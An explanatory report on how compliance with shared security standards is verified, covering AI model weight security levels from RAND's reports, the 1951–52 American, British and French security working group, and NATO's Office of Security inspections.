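# Verifying compliance with shared security standards: self-attestation, shared agencies and joint panels

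## What a shared security standard is, and three ways to check it

A security standard is a written set of protective measures that several parties agree to apply to the same kind of secret or asset. Each measure is called a control. One control might require two people to approve before anyone copies a protected file; another might require visitors to a data centre to sign a log. Allied governments write such standards for the military secrets they exchange, and public authorities write them for banks, defence contractors and nuclear sites. In the past few years, researchers and security staff have begun to draft them for advanced AI models. Agreeing to a standard doesn't ensure that everyone follows it, and the ways of checking differ in what they cost, what they detect and how much the checked party has to reveal.

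### Why parties want a common standard

An attacker needs only one copy of a secret, so a secret that several parties hold is roughly as safe as its weakest holder. Suppose three parties hold the same file. In any year, two of them each have a 1 per cent chance of losing it to a thief, and the third has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one party loses the file is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80), or about 22 per cent. If one of the careful parties halves its own risk, the total stays above 21 per cent. If the careless party halves its risk, the total falls to about 12 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, since a thief who can choose will go to the careless party first. This invented example shows why a careful holder has more to gain from improving its partner's security than from improving its own.

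Competition gives companies a further reason to want a shared standard. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that an AI company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same. A shared standard removes that disadvantage, provided the rivals keep to it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that federal agencies and industry consortia had set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. A company that cannot see whether its competitors comply has a motive to skimp on security, so a shared standard needs a way to check compliance from the start.

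### Who gathers the evidence, who judges it, who sees the result

In self-attestation, a party formally states that it meets the standard. A shared agency is a permanent body that serves all the parties and assesses each one with its own staff. A joint panel is a team drawn from the parties themselves that reviews each party's practices in turn. Third-party assessors are a related form. They are outside firms, usually hired and paid by the party they check.

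| Arrangement | Who gathers the evidence | Who judges it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The party's own staff | The party's own officials | The others see a signed statement; the evidence stays at home |
| Shared agency | The agency's inspectors | The agency | The inspected party, and the others as far as the founding agreement allows |
| Joint panel | Delegates from the parties | The delegates together | Every party, through its own delegates |
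| Third-party assessor | The firm's staff | The firm | The client sees the full report; the others usually see a certificate |

Self-attestation is cheap and reveals no confidential information to outsiders. Its value depends on the signer's honesty and competence, and on the consequences of signing falsely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a recent draft for AI companies, has an element of self-attestation. It borrows the building rules that American intelligence agencies apply to rooms for handling secret intelligence, and makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the authority that accredits the facility.

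A shared agency can apply the same standard to every party because the same inspectors visit every site. But it depends on the parties for its budget and access, and a party that dislikes a finding can put pressure on either. A joint panel includes people from each party, so the parties don't have to trust an intermediary. Its members take turns inspecting and hosting, which discourages harassment but may also discourage candour, because a delegate who writes a harsh report can expect one in return when the roles are reversed.

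RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, defines third-party evaluation of an AI model as an assessment of its capabilities, safety or security posture by an organisation distinct from the developer. An organisation can be distinct from the developer without being independent of it. For example, an assessor that wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

In practice, designers combine these forms. Mitch and colleagues compare several governance regimes, including a voluntary certification scheme under an industry consortium that uses a self-assessment, then a third-party audit, then a committee review.

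### Model weights, and the attackers that each level should stop

For an AI developer the most valuable single asset is often a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) set out how lopsided the economics are. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. A thief skips the first bill and pays only the second. (He also needs the model's architecture, but RAND thought that he might infer it from the weights.)

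A thief who steals a model's weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in guidance that organisations holding a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, says that when developers publish weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where misuse is harder to monitor. Misuse of stolen weights is also harder to monitor, and nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

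Weights sit in very large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, which helps a defender and, later, an inspector. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads and can leak through casual talk.

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and tied each to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of those classes, with the staff, time and money each implies.

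| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
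| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

The levels are cumulative, and they require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND expresses less confidence at higher levels. It writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of what that class attempts), but that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most such operations. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, but according to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders can now use proven technology to construct SL5 facilities for running finished models. That conclusion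 does not extend to training. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft also covers training, want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they list as an open question whether training spread over several sites would be possible at all under their restrictions.

### RAND's control set for SL3

The 2024 benchmarks gave security teams something to aim at, but nobody could pass or fail them, and RAND described them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, said that work was still needed to define what each level concretely requires and how organisations can verify compliance.

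The following month, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gave a partial answer for SL3, proposing 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors (routes to the weights) that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. RAND based them on NIST SP 800-53, the American standards institute's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues based their SL5 draft on the same catalogue, reasoning that high-security organisations already use it and that companies can quickly see which requirements are new.

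RAND's 2024 benchmark for the same level includes multiparty authorisation, a copy-resistant interface and an insider-threat programme. Under multiparty authorisation, no single employee can approve a sensitive interaction with the weights, and the process leaves logs that an assessor can check. With a copy-resistant interface, researchers work with the weights only through software that reduces the risk of an illicit copy. This is practical because most uses of a model do not require anyone to read out the whole file, and an expert can assess the interface by reading its code. The insider-threat programme is harder to assess. It rests largely on people's judgement about colleagues, so an outsider will struggle to tell whether it works well.

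### Compliance and security

Checking a standard can mean finding out whether a control exists on paper, whether it works in practice, or whether the asset is actually safe, and people easily confuse the three.

A standard might require two people to approve any copy of the weights. An assessor can read the policy to confirm that the rule exists on paper. To check that it works, the assessor tries to make a copy with only one approval and goes through the logs to see whether the second approver ever refuses a request or just approves them all without review. Even if the rule passes both checks, the weights may still be on a backup server that it does not cover. RAND gives nearly the same example, in which a company can defend itself thoroughly everywhere else and still lose the weights through a less secure copy. Strength against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap in another,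 so a score of 261 out of 262 controls is little evidence of security unless the assessor knows which control is missing.

A party complies if it has the controls and they operate, but it is secure only if attackers fail. Depending on how a control is worded, a party can comply without being secure. For example, a table of controls from RAND includes the line "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only," which a company can satisfy with twenty authorised people or two thousand. An assessor can confirm that the company meets this control without judging whether too many people have access, a question on which the experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report disagreed. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

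Controls also differ in how much they improve security. FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, worked with federal cyber-defence staff to score each NIST SP 800-53 control by its effect against prevalent threats, as described in its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*. Scoring is harder for AI. RAND's experts agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Panel members could therefore agree on all the facts about a site but disagree about whether it is safe.

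This confusion appears in ordinary claims about the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, says the security posture of frontier AI companies is "broadly equivalent" to SL3. That could mean any of three very different things, namely that the companies have suitable policies, that they follow those policies, or that a crime syndicate trying to steal from them would fail.

The most direct way to test whether model weights are secure is to try to steal them. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes testing by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code, and SL4 adds deliberate attempts to extract the weights. If ten professionals fail after a few months, that is evidence about groups of roughly that size, but it doesn't show whether a hundred people backed by a state could succeed.

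### Why a weapons count is easier

Security is harder to inspect than a declared missile stockpile. An arms inspector can count the missiles at a declared base, and a stolen one will be missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. Arms inspectors still struggle to find weapons that a state has hidden or not declared. Security, though, is a property of a whole organisation, so inspectors can't count it even at a declared site, and it can lapse the day after they visit.

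A clean record also proves little, because a party can sincerely declare that it has lost nothing and be wrong. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The size of the weights makes verification somewhat easier. A one-terabyte file needs about three months to pass through a connection capped at one megabit per second. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore includes hardware limits on output, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on bandwidth that would prevent theft of the weights even if other measures fail. An inspector can measure such a cap, which makes it about as close to a missile count as this field gets. However, some of RAND's experts thought output limits were ineffective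 and would greatly hinder legitimate use. An inspector can also check only the connections they know about.

Inspectors can themselves be a security risk, because someone who learns where the weights sit, which alarms work and who holds the keys has learned much of what a thief needs. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and outside vendors with access to information, and an inspector is exposed to all of these. At SL4, RAND wants companies to treat details of their defences as sensitive. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* would hold outside evaluators to least privilege and data minimisation, meaning they get only the access and information the job requires. It also warns against letting security concerns block evaluations that matter for safety.

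The danger varies by arrangement. Self-attestation gives no one new inside knowledge of a party's defences. A shared agency holds descriptions of every party's defences in one place, which makes it a valuable target for theft. On a joint panel of rivals, a member may report to the intelligence service that the controls are meant to keep out. Arms control and nuclear inspectors have a partial remedy called managed access, a set of rules that lets the host hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. For example, a host can cover a warhead with a sheet and still let inspectors count it. Deciding what to cover is harder in a security inspection, because the inspectors need to examine the defences that the host wants to protect.

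## The American, British and French security panel of 1951 and 1952

News of Klaus Fuchs's arrest broke on 3 February 1950. Fuchs, a physicist in Britain's atomic programme, had worked on the American bomb in New York and Los Alamos and had passed crucial information about it to the Soviet Union. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, describe two failures of British checks on him. During the war, British officials cleared him for secret work despite the concerns of MI5, Britain's Security Service, after a senior colleague vouched for him. MI5 then watched him for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers.

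After the case, American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington to discuss security standards for atomic energy. The Canadian record is the Department of External Affairs' *Minutes of the Tripartite Conference on Atomic Energy Standards*, and a separate *Report to the Combined Policy Committee* went to the three governments' joint body on atomic matters. Kassimeris and Price write that Clement Attlee's government saw a need to prove to Washington that it was serious about security, and introduced "positive vetting" for people in atomic work. This added inquiries into a person's character and background to the older method, negative vetting, which meant looking up the person's name in MI5's files.

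A wider arrangement, with France in place of Canada, covered every kind of classified information. The Tripartite Security Working Group (1952) reviewed security in the United States, Britain and France in turn, with delegates from all three countries present each time. The group's second report, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2014, describes in unusual detail how a joint panel worked, including the films the hosts showed.

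### The standards of June 1951

The three delegations first compared their governments' rules and methods for protecting classified matter. On 4 June 1951 they approved a report intended to make exchanging information easier through close coordination and mutual confidence. It set out principles and standards for each government to build into its own system. The delegates wanted security to be "comparable in all the countries" to protect their shared secrets. They did not ask for identical systems, which would have been unachievable because the United States had a loyalty programme that screened every civilian federal employee, while France had no law under which a minister could dismiss an official for his political opinions.

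The principles required each country's measures to cover everyone with access to classified matter and every building that held it. The measures had to identify people whose employment would endanger that matter, provide for removing them, and keep out anyone without authority. They also had to be based on "need to know", the rule that people see only the secrets their work requires.

The standards turned the principles into instructions on organisation, personnel, buildings and industry. Anyone whose duties required access to material graded above RESTRICTED needed a clearance first. Supervisors had to watch for changes in their staff's attitudes and habits, departments had to keep records of clearances, and private firms had to protect secrets to the same standard as the government. The wording allowed very different practices. In the text that the delegates reprinted in 1952, a clearance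 rests on an investigation by a qualified national agency "or other enquiry". That would cover an American background investigation, in which agents interviewed neighbours and employers, as well as a British check of MI5's files.

The delegates made five recommendations to their governments:

1. Accept the principles and standards.
2. Tell the other two governments, as soon as possible, what you think of them.
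3. Put the accepted ones into effect as rapidly and completely as possible.
4. Hold regular meetings to observe how each country applies them.
5. Keep up the contacts made at those meetings, to exchange information on security systems and problems.

The governments completed the first two by exchanging diplomatic notes. The fourth, the verification clause, created no inspection body and set no penalty, so a government that fell short risked only the disapproval of its two allies and perhaps their reluctance to share information.

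### Three capitals in six weeks

In August 1952 the three governments arranged a new round of meetings. The delegates were to hear what each government had done since 1951, examine offices and factories they had not visited before, and reconsider the standards in light of what they learned. About fifteen officials took part. The American delegates came from the State Department, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the armed services. The five British members included two from MI5, and the three French members came from the prime minister's defence secretariat, the armed forces' security service and a police intelligence branch.

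The first week took place in Washington, from 27 to 31 October. General Omar Bradley opened it, and officials then lectured on the constitutional basis of American security, the new rules for classifying documents, and the screening and dismissal of federal employees. At the FBI the visitors inspected the filing system, toured the laboratory and watched a film called *A Day at the F.B.I.* They also visited an Air Force investigations office. On Thursday they went to two plants in Maryland, the Bendix electronics works at Towson and the Glenn L. Martin aircraft factory at Middle River, where managers explained the security measures before leading a tour. On the last day the American chairman, S. D. Boykin, summed up his country's performance against the 1951 report.

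The London visit ran from 12 to 18 November and began with an introductory talk by Sir Norman Brook. The visitors heard from the Treasury on personnel security, inspected the War Office registry, where clerks filed its papers, and saw the war room at the Ministry of Defence. Dick White of MI5 spoke about the agency. At the Royal Air Force station at Benson, the hosts demonstrated the police dogs they used on large sites that they could not fully fence or man. The week also included a meeting on Britain's progress since 1951, and it ended with visits to two aircraft companies, Gloster in Gloucester and Bristol in Bristol.

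The Paris programme ran from 21 to 28 November. French officials described their new interministerial security committee and lectured on personnel checks, counter-espionage and the French Communist Party. The visitors saw the headquarters of the national police, the aeronautical research establishment ONERA, the test-flight field at Brétigny, a state armaments establishment at Saint-Cloud and the Hispano-Suiza factory. The delegates then stayed in Paris to write their report, and the three chairmen approved it on 8 December, six weeks after the opening talk in Washington.

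The panel's inspectors also ran security at home. This gave the panel expertise that a shared agency would have taken years to build, but it also meant that a delegate could be host, witness and reviewer at once. George Carey Foster, for example, headed the Foreign Office's Security Department, led the British delegation and gave the London talk on his own department's work.

### Two delegations write about the third

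Each pair of countries wrote a joint commentary on the third. If the two disagreed, either could add a comment under its own name. The Americans did this to express regret that neither Britain nor France had a central fingerprint system for security work. All three delegations then approved the whole report, including the criticisms. The Tripartite Security Working Group warned its members against judging a foreign system by how closely it resembled their own, and asked them to compare effectiveness instead.

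The British and French told the Americans that the United States controlled relations with the press too loosely and needed more restricted areas in buildings open to the public. They doubted that the separate security agencies in the Department of Defense applied the same policy, and proposed replacing them with a single agency. They also thought American screening was "too comprehensive", because officials who screen everybody may give too little attention to the cases that matter.

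Britain received the longest list of criticisms. The American and French delegates found that nobody centrally reviewed the rules ministries made for themselves, so there was no assurance that ministries applied the government's security handbook consistently. They also found no common written standard for deciding when a person needed a full field investigation, and no written criteria for risks other than subversion, such as unstable character. They thought British officials relied too much on checking names against MI5's files and used positive vetting for too few posts. They wanted it for everyone with access to TOP SECRET material, apart from well-known officials. The delegates generally approved of British physical security, though they noted a lack of modern equipment, and they praised British industry's willingness to carry out the government's suggestions.

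The British and Americans wrote that France's interministerial committee had wide powers but had so far studied only a few subjects. The police and intelligence agencies had collected a lot of information on subversion but had not pooled it properly. France had no legal basis for keeping Communists, fascists and other "subversive elements" out of posts with access to secrets, although legislation was on its way. The new programme for civil ministries had mostly not been put into practice. The British and Americans ended their commentary by crediting the French authorities with considerable progress in most fields.

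These comments show how much a panel's verdict depends on who sits on it. The French delegates signed one commentary with the British that called American screening too broad, and another with the Americans that asked the British to screen more people more deeply. The panel also mixed judgments of compliance with its members' own preferences. The agreed standard required clearances only for access above RESTRICTED. The American and French delegates acknowledged that Britain carried out normal vetting at that level, but still asked it to vet every civilian employee and applicant.

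Reciprocity also let members raise other grievances. The Americans listed their 1952 immigration law among the steps that implemented the common standards. The British replied that its visa rules would slow shipping at far too high a cost. They also argued, on security grounds, that the new seamen's identity papers would be more valuable to a thief than the old ones. The French admitted that they did not know the law in detail, but worried about its effect on seamen's morale.

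After each criticism, the delegation concerned had to re-examine the point and show at the next meeting either that the criticism lacked a sufficient basis or that its government had acted. This put the burden of proof on the criticized government. But the same three delegations would hear the answer, and no outside body could settle a dispute between them.

The visits also led the delegates to draft amendments to the standards, several of which resemble the practice of a particular member country. A proposed test of "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty matches the standard in a recent American executive order. A passage on hiding the location of vital factories names light aero clubs and advertising agencies, which British officials had just been warning about aerial photographs. The revised rule on guarding buildings mentions police dogs. The delegates postponed formal adoption until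 the next meeting because some national programmes were too new to evaluate.

### What changed afterwards

France changed most on paper. A decree of January 1952 created the permanent interministerial committee and required every ministry to appoint a security officer. A general instruction on classified information followed in May, and regulations for private defence firms in September. The May instruction took its criteria for selecting trusted personnel from the 1951 report, according to the French account, and the rules on buildings and documents followed the report's spirit. Firms had reason to cooperate because the government could cancel a contract without compensation if the contractor ignored the security service's advice about an employee. These texts are good evidence that the panel influenced French rules, but weaker evidence about conduct in the ministries, where the British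 and American reviewers thought implementation had barely begun.

Britain told the panel that by accepting the 1951 report it had committed itself to checking everyone with access above RESTRICTED against MI5's records. It said that vetting was therefore running about a third faster than when the group first met. The Ministry of Defence had also extended an advisory letter on publishing sensitive information from some 400 selected firms to about 4,000. The claim about vetting is the clearest case of a government attributing a change in practice to the panel, though Britain was addressing the panel itself, which wanted to hear it.

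Accounts differ on why Britain introduced positive vetting. Kassimeris and Price, citing Peter Hennessy and Gail Brownfeld's article *Britain's Cold War Security Purge* (1982), connect it to the Fuchs case and the need to reassure the Americans. *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present* (Gonzales, 2026), a review of Daniel Lomas's book of the same name, reports his argument that the flight of two British diplomats in 1951 drove its introduction, and that it was a distinctly British solution, not a hasty response to American pressure. These accounts are partly compatible because positive vetting was introduced in stages. It began with atomic work. Attlee's government agreed in principle to a broader scheme in its last days in 1951, and Churchill's government then announced it.

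This evidence does not show that the tripartite panel played a leading role in positive vetting. The British said only that they had introduced the procedure since the 1951 report. The panel's later advice to rely less on name checks also had limited effect, because Britain kept them as its basic screening method for decades. According to Gonzales, Britain processed 233,000 negative vetting cases in 1967, rejecting 2,373 current officials and 3,790 applicants.

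The American record is the thinnest. The United States reported that it had continued its existing programmes and added several measures, including uniform rules, introduced in September 1951, for handling classified information. It did not say that the panel had affected any of these.

The delegates asked their governments to reconvene the group by 1 October 1953 to hear the answers to the criticisms and decide on the amendments. They also set up a permanent liaison between the delegations and wanted the three governments to explore whether the rest of NATO could accept the same standards. (NATO already had a security system, revised in April 1952.) The liaison continued, and a diplomatic paper of 2 December 1953, included in NSA's *Agreed Portion of Brief for Approach to the French on Communications Security* (1953), refers to the group as still existing and calls it a "very successful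 liaison channel". The paper mentions no meeting that autumn, so it is uncertain whether any of the three governments ever answered the criticisms, and therefore whether they fulfilled the duty to re-examine.

### What the visitors could not see

On 4 June 1951 the panel approved its first report, in which the delegates agreed that every country must detect people whose employment would endanger its secrets. Britain had just failed to do so in two serious cases. Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two Foreign Office officials who had been spying for the Soviet Union, had fled the country in May.

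A memorandum by Scott (1951), *Immediate Conclusion and Recommendation Presented by the Subcommittee on Security*, records that the group spent time in London during the first round of visits. Lomas and Murphy (2023), in *The Foreign Office ‘Thought Police’*, show that British investigators had by then identified Maclean as the prime suspect in a leak from the Washington embassy in 1944 and 1945. Carey Foster was one of the few people who knew about the deciphered Soviet telegrams behind the case, and he wrote to a colleague about it in early May. A host government is very unlikely to interrupt a secret investigation to inform visiting delegations, so a panel of allies may visit a country without learning the most important fact about its security.

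It is fairer to judge visiting officials by whether they could have found the weaknesses that let the spies survive than by whether they could have caught the spies. Lomas and Murphy's account suggests that the worst of these weaknesses were habits. In Cairo, Maclean broke a colleague's leg in a drunken incident and later wrecked a flat used by American embassy staff. The British embassy sent him home for treatment, but the details began to reach the Security Department only after nearly ten months, because his superiors blamed drink and overwork and saw no security problem. Burgess took official telegrams home and talked indiscreetly about secret matters on a trip to Gibraltar and Tangier. His superiors reprimanded him and then posted him to Washington.

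Colleagues knew a good deal but did not report it. Sir Gladwyn Jebb, Britain's representative at the United Nations, later admitted that he had long thought Burgess a deplorable choice for the service but had reported nothing, since "to say nothing is often the line of least resistance". One ambassador objected to submitting an overdue report on a member of his staff because, he said, everyone knew the man too well to need one. The Foreign Office's structure made this worse. Its Security Department had a mostly advisory role, while a separate Personnel Department controlled careers, and White thought that Maclean would have come under suspicion earlier if the departments had pooled their information.

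The 1952 programme was unlikely to uncover this. The hosts chose the speakers and sites, and announced them in advance. In London the delegates heard senior officials and watched demonstrations, but they visited no embassy, although the leak in Maclean's case had come from one. A security officer who started work at the Washington embassy in 1948 immediately found unattended offices, papers lying about and despatch boxes in the corridors. He had the advantage of working there. The staff then obstructed him, which an afternoon visitor would not have experienced either.

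The British told the panel how much faster vetting was going but not how many people were still waiting, a figure the panel could have asked for. An internal Foreign Office inquiry under Sir Alexander Cadogan, which reported in November 1951 after thirteen meetings, found that officials had screened fewer than half of the posts in the senior branch, although they had decided in 1946 to vet all its existing members. Cadogan's committee also called the check against MI5's files "only a very mild precaution", because it had turned up nothing against either Burgess or Maclean.

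A year later the American and French delegates reached much the same judgement about name checks. They also noticed that criteria for unstable character were missing, which bears directly on the Burgess case. Lectures and rulebooks were enough to show them flaws in the design of British security. They would have needed a sample of personnel files, a count of people who had not been vetted, and private conversations with junior staff to learn how far practice fell short of the rules.

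Access to files does not guarantee candour, however. Lomas and Murphy report that a senior official welcomed the idea of the Cadogan inquiry partly because it would forestall a more disruptive one, and the committee largely cleared the Foreign Office of blame. It paid special attention to homosexuality as a security risk and a source of scandal, a focus that Lomas and Murphy suggest diverted criticism from the department's culture. The Foreign Office went on to bar homosexuals until 1991, which seriously harmed people who had done nothing wrong. The panel pressed Britain for written rules on character without warning that a government might write bad ones.

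### Reciprocity as a way into Paris

British planning for the group, in which three governments inspected one another, began with worries about France. The Chiefs of Staff approved a report on security in France on 21 June 1950. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *Brief for Discussions on the Security of a Certain Country* (1950), where the "certain country" was France, followed on 18 July.

British officials had expected meetings in London and Paris to be enough. When the Americans proposed starting in Washington, the British were inclined to accept, mainly to avoid further delay. But they objected when the Americans suggested examining only the three defence ministries. The British wanted the group to inquire as widely as possible in Paris, across the French ministries, the armed services and the organisations responsible for research, production and supply. They thought that confining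 it to the French Ministry of Defence would seriously limit its usefulness.

In 1951 the secret US-UK Conference on Security of French Communications made the tripartite group's purpose clearer. Its tentative draft *Report by the Committee on Security to the Executive Committee* describes the group as surveying French internal security and comparing French rules with British and American ones. It advises against approaching the French about their ciphers until the group has reported. The British and American governments knew little about how France screened its cipher staff or guarded its cipher offices, and Scott, who chaired the conference's security subcommittee, proposed to find out through the group. The American and British teams would demonstrate their own procedures in London "so as to prepare a basis for inquiry in Paris".

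The Americans and British showed the French how they screened their own cipher staff, which entitled them to ask how the French screened theirs. Scott ruled out any discussion of codes, the transmission of messages or the handling of cipher material, so the French would learn about vetting and physical security but nothing about the systems these measures protected. In such an arrangement, a party that wants to ask about a subject has to be willing to answer questions about its own practices on that subject, which gives the weaker side some protection.

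The Americans and British were far harsher about French security in private than in the shared report. The US-UK Conference on Security of French Communications described the French government as infiltrated by Communists, torn by internal feuds and careless with secrets. It considered the Air Ministry a particularly bad offender and the postal and telegraph service seriously penetrated. It estimated that perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the ranks of the French army and air force were Communists. Its members admitted they had no direct evidence that Communists in French posts were passing secrets to Moscow, but they thought it prudent to assume so.

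In the commentary of December 1952, the Americans and British named no suspect ministry and gave no estimate of Communist numbers. They raised the subject by noting that France lacked the legal power to remove Communists, which the French delegates had themselves explained. France had tightened its rules in the meantime, so some of the difference may reflect real improvement. Tact probably explains much of the rest. If so, the shared report understated what the Americans and British believed, and a reader who relied on it alone would have judged France safer than they did.

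The group did more than provide cover for an inspection of France. The British accepted a long list of criticisms in an area where they had much to be embarrassed about, and the Americans heard unwelcome comments on their press relations and their screening. If the only aim had been to inspect France, the other two governments could have arranged a week of polite formalities in each of their own capitals. Governments that set up a reciprocal panel because they suspect one member may also want a genuine review of their own security, and the panel may find real faults in it.

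The communications conference worried that approaching the French in stages might expose Washington and London to accusations of insincerity. The tripartite group could have drawn the same accusation if the French had discovered how the other two members worked together. By 1953 the two governments were using the group as a discreet channel. France had one of the panel's three votes, but a planning paper released by the NSA assigned a combined Anglo-American group to coordinate the other two governments' proposals before the French saw them. In the paper they prepared for Paris that December, the two governments acknowledged weaknesses in their own communications and suggested that the French might have noticed similar ones. One experienced member from each delegation would arrange technical talks, and the full working group would not consider the matter, for added privacy.

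## NATO's security rules and the office that inspects them

The delegates who met in Paris in 1952 hoped the rest of NATO might accept their standards, but the alliance was building its own system. It came to rely on the NATO Office of Security, a permanent body within the alliance's international staff in Brussels that inspects how each country protects the secrets NATO shares with it.

### From a committee of three to a permanent office

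The first arrangement was less neutral. Under an early plan for the alliance's security, released by the American NSA, the United States, Britain and France were in charge as the tripartite group. Their representatives formed a Security Coordinating Committee, which supervised security throughout NATO and periodically examined how the system was working. Security officials from other members took part only when the committee wanted their help. Those members still had a say in policies that affected the whole alliance, because such policies needed final approval from the Council, where every member has a seat.

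In 1955 NATO issued a common rulebook, C-M(55)15(Final), which lasted until 2002. In the 1972 edition, NATO explained that the word "NATO" stamped on a document meant it belonged to the alliance. A member could pass a classified NATO document to outsiders only under set conditions. An inspector can therefore answer a government that resents the visit by pointing out that the NATO documents it holds belong to the alliance.

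Amending the rules was slow and orderly. In one round, recorded in NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980), the Security Committee agreed on changes in March, and in July the acting secretary general sent them to the Council for approval as replacement pages.

The current policy, C-M(2002)49, dates from 17 June 2002. By September 2015 it had reached its twelfth amendment, on industrial security, which NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015) introduces. A full revision followed in 2020. The Council approved the 2015 amendment under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects before the deadline. Because one objection can stop a change, a country that would fail a stricter rule can block it until the others accept a weaker one. The official responsible for the 2015 amendment worked in the Office of Security,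 which inspects members and so also helps to prepare the rules. Its inspectors should therefore know what a rule is for, but they may be slow to conclude that the rule is flawed.

### The national authority and the visiting inspector

Each member must name a national security authority, an office in its own government that is responsible for NATO secrets in that country. The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* lists its two main tasks as exchanging secret information with other countries and with organisations such as NATO, and issuing certificates to officials who need access to that information. The authority must also ensure that someone regularly inspects the ministries, military units and other national bodies that hold NATO papers. It isn't independent of the government it checks; Estonia's current secrecy act, published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, defines it as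 a unit of a government body.

National authorities turn NATO's security policy into domestic instructions. In the United States, the main instruction is USSAN Instruction 1-69. The U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* contains the minimum that people must be told before they first get access to NATO classified information, and it encourages agencies and contractors to add material for their own circumstances.

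Computer systems need separate approval. NATO uses accreditation, in which a designated authority formally certifies that a system meets the security requirements. Mykolas Romeris University (2026), in Lithuania, contrasts this with the European Union's method, which relies mainly on conformity assessment under market law.

The Office of Security assesses whether the national system as a whole protects NATO's information, and leaves routine checks on individual offices to the national authority. That authority therefore inspects offices in its own country and is itself inspected when the Office's staff visit from Brussels.

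In May 2012, for example, a representative of the office travelled to Skopje with a NATO team that was there from the 7th to the 10th. Macedonia was then a candidate for membership. According to the Directorate for Security of Classified Information's *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)* (2012), the inspector examined the directorate itself and the registries where ministries and other state bodies keep classified documents. The inspection was meant to measure progress since the previous one, and its results were to go into NATO's report on the country's preparations for membership. The hosts heard during the visit or soon after that the inspector's initial assessment was positive. They published that assessment, but a government is less likely to publish a bad one.

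It is harder to establish how often members receive such a visit. The early plan called for "periodic examination", and the current policy also requires periodic surveys of national systems, but "periodic" doesn't specify how soon the office must return.

The consequences of a bad report depend heavily on whether the country has already joined. Roberts (2003), in *NATO, Secrecy, and the Right to Information*, describes the pressure on candidates. In 1999 NATO told them that its security policy required them to have sufficient safeguards for its most sensitive information. Governments in central and eastern Europe then hurried to pass secrecy laws before the Prague summit of November 2002, where NATO would decide who could join. In April 2002 a colonel from the Romanian Intelligence Service went to a Senate committee to report "signals from Brussels" about its bill on classified information.

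Few inspectors have as much leverage as the office has over a candidate, but it loses most of that leverage when the candidate becomes a member. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, though the allies can share less information. Lobjakas (2009), in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany carefully filtered the intelligence they gave to NATO, which then had 26 members. Filtering protects the country that does it, but it doesn't correct the fault that made that country cautious. A government can also filter intelligence without reading an inspection report or telling the ally concerned.

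### Herman Simm

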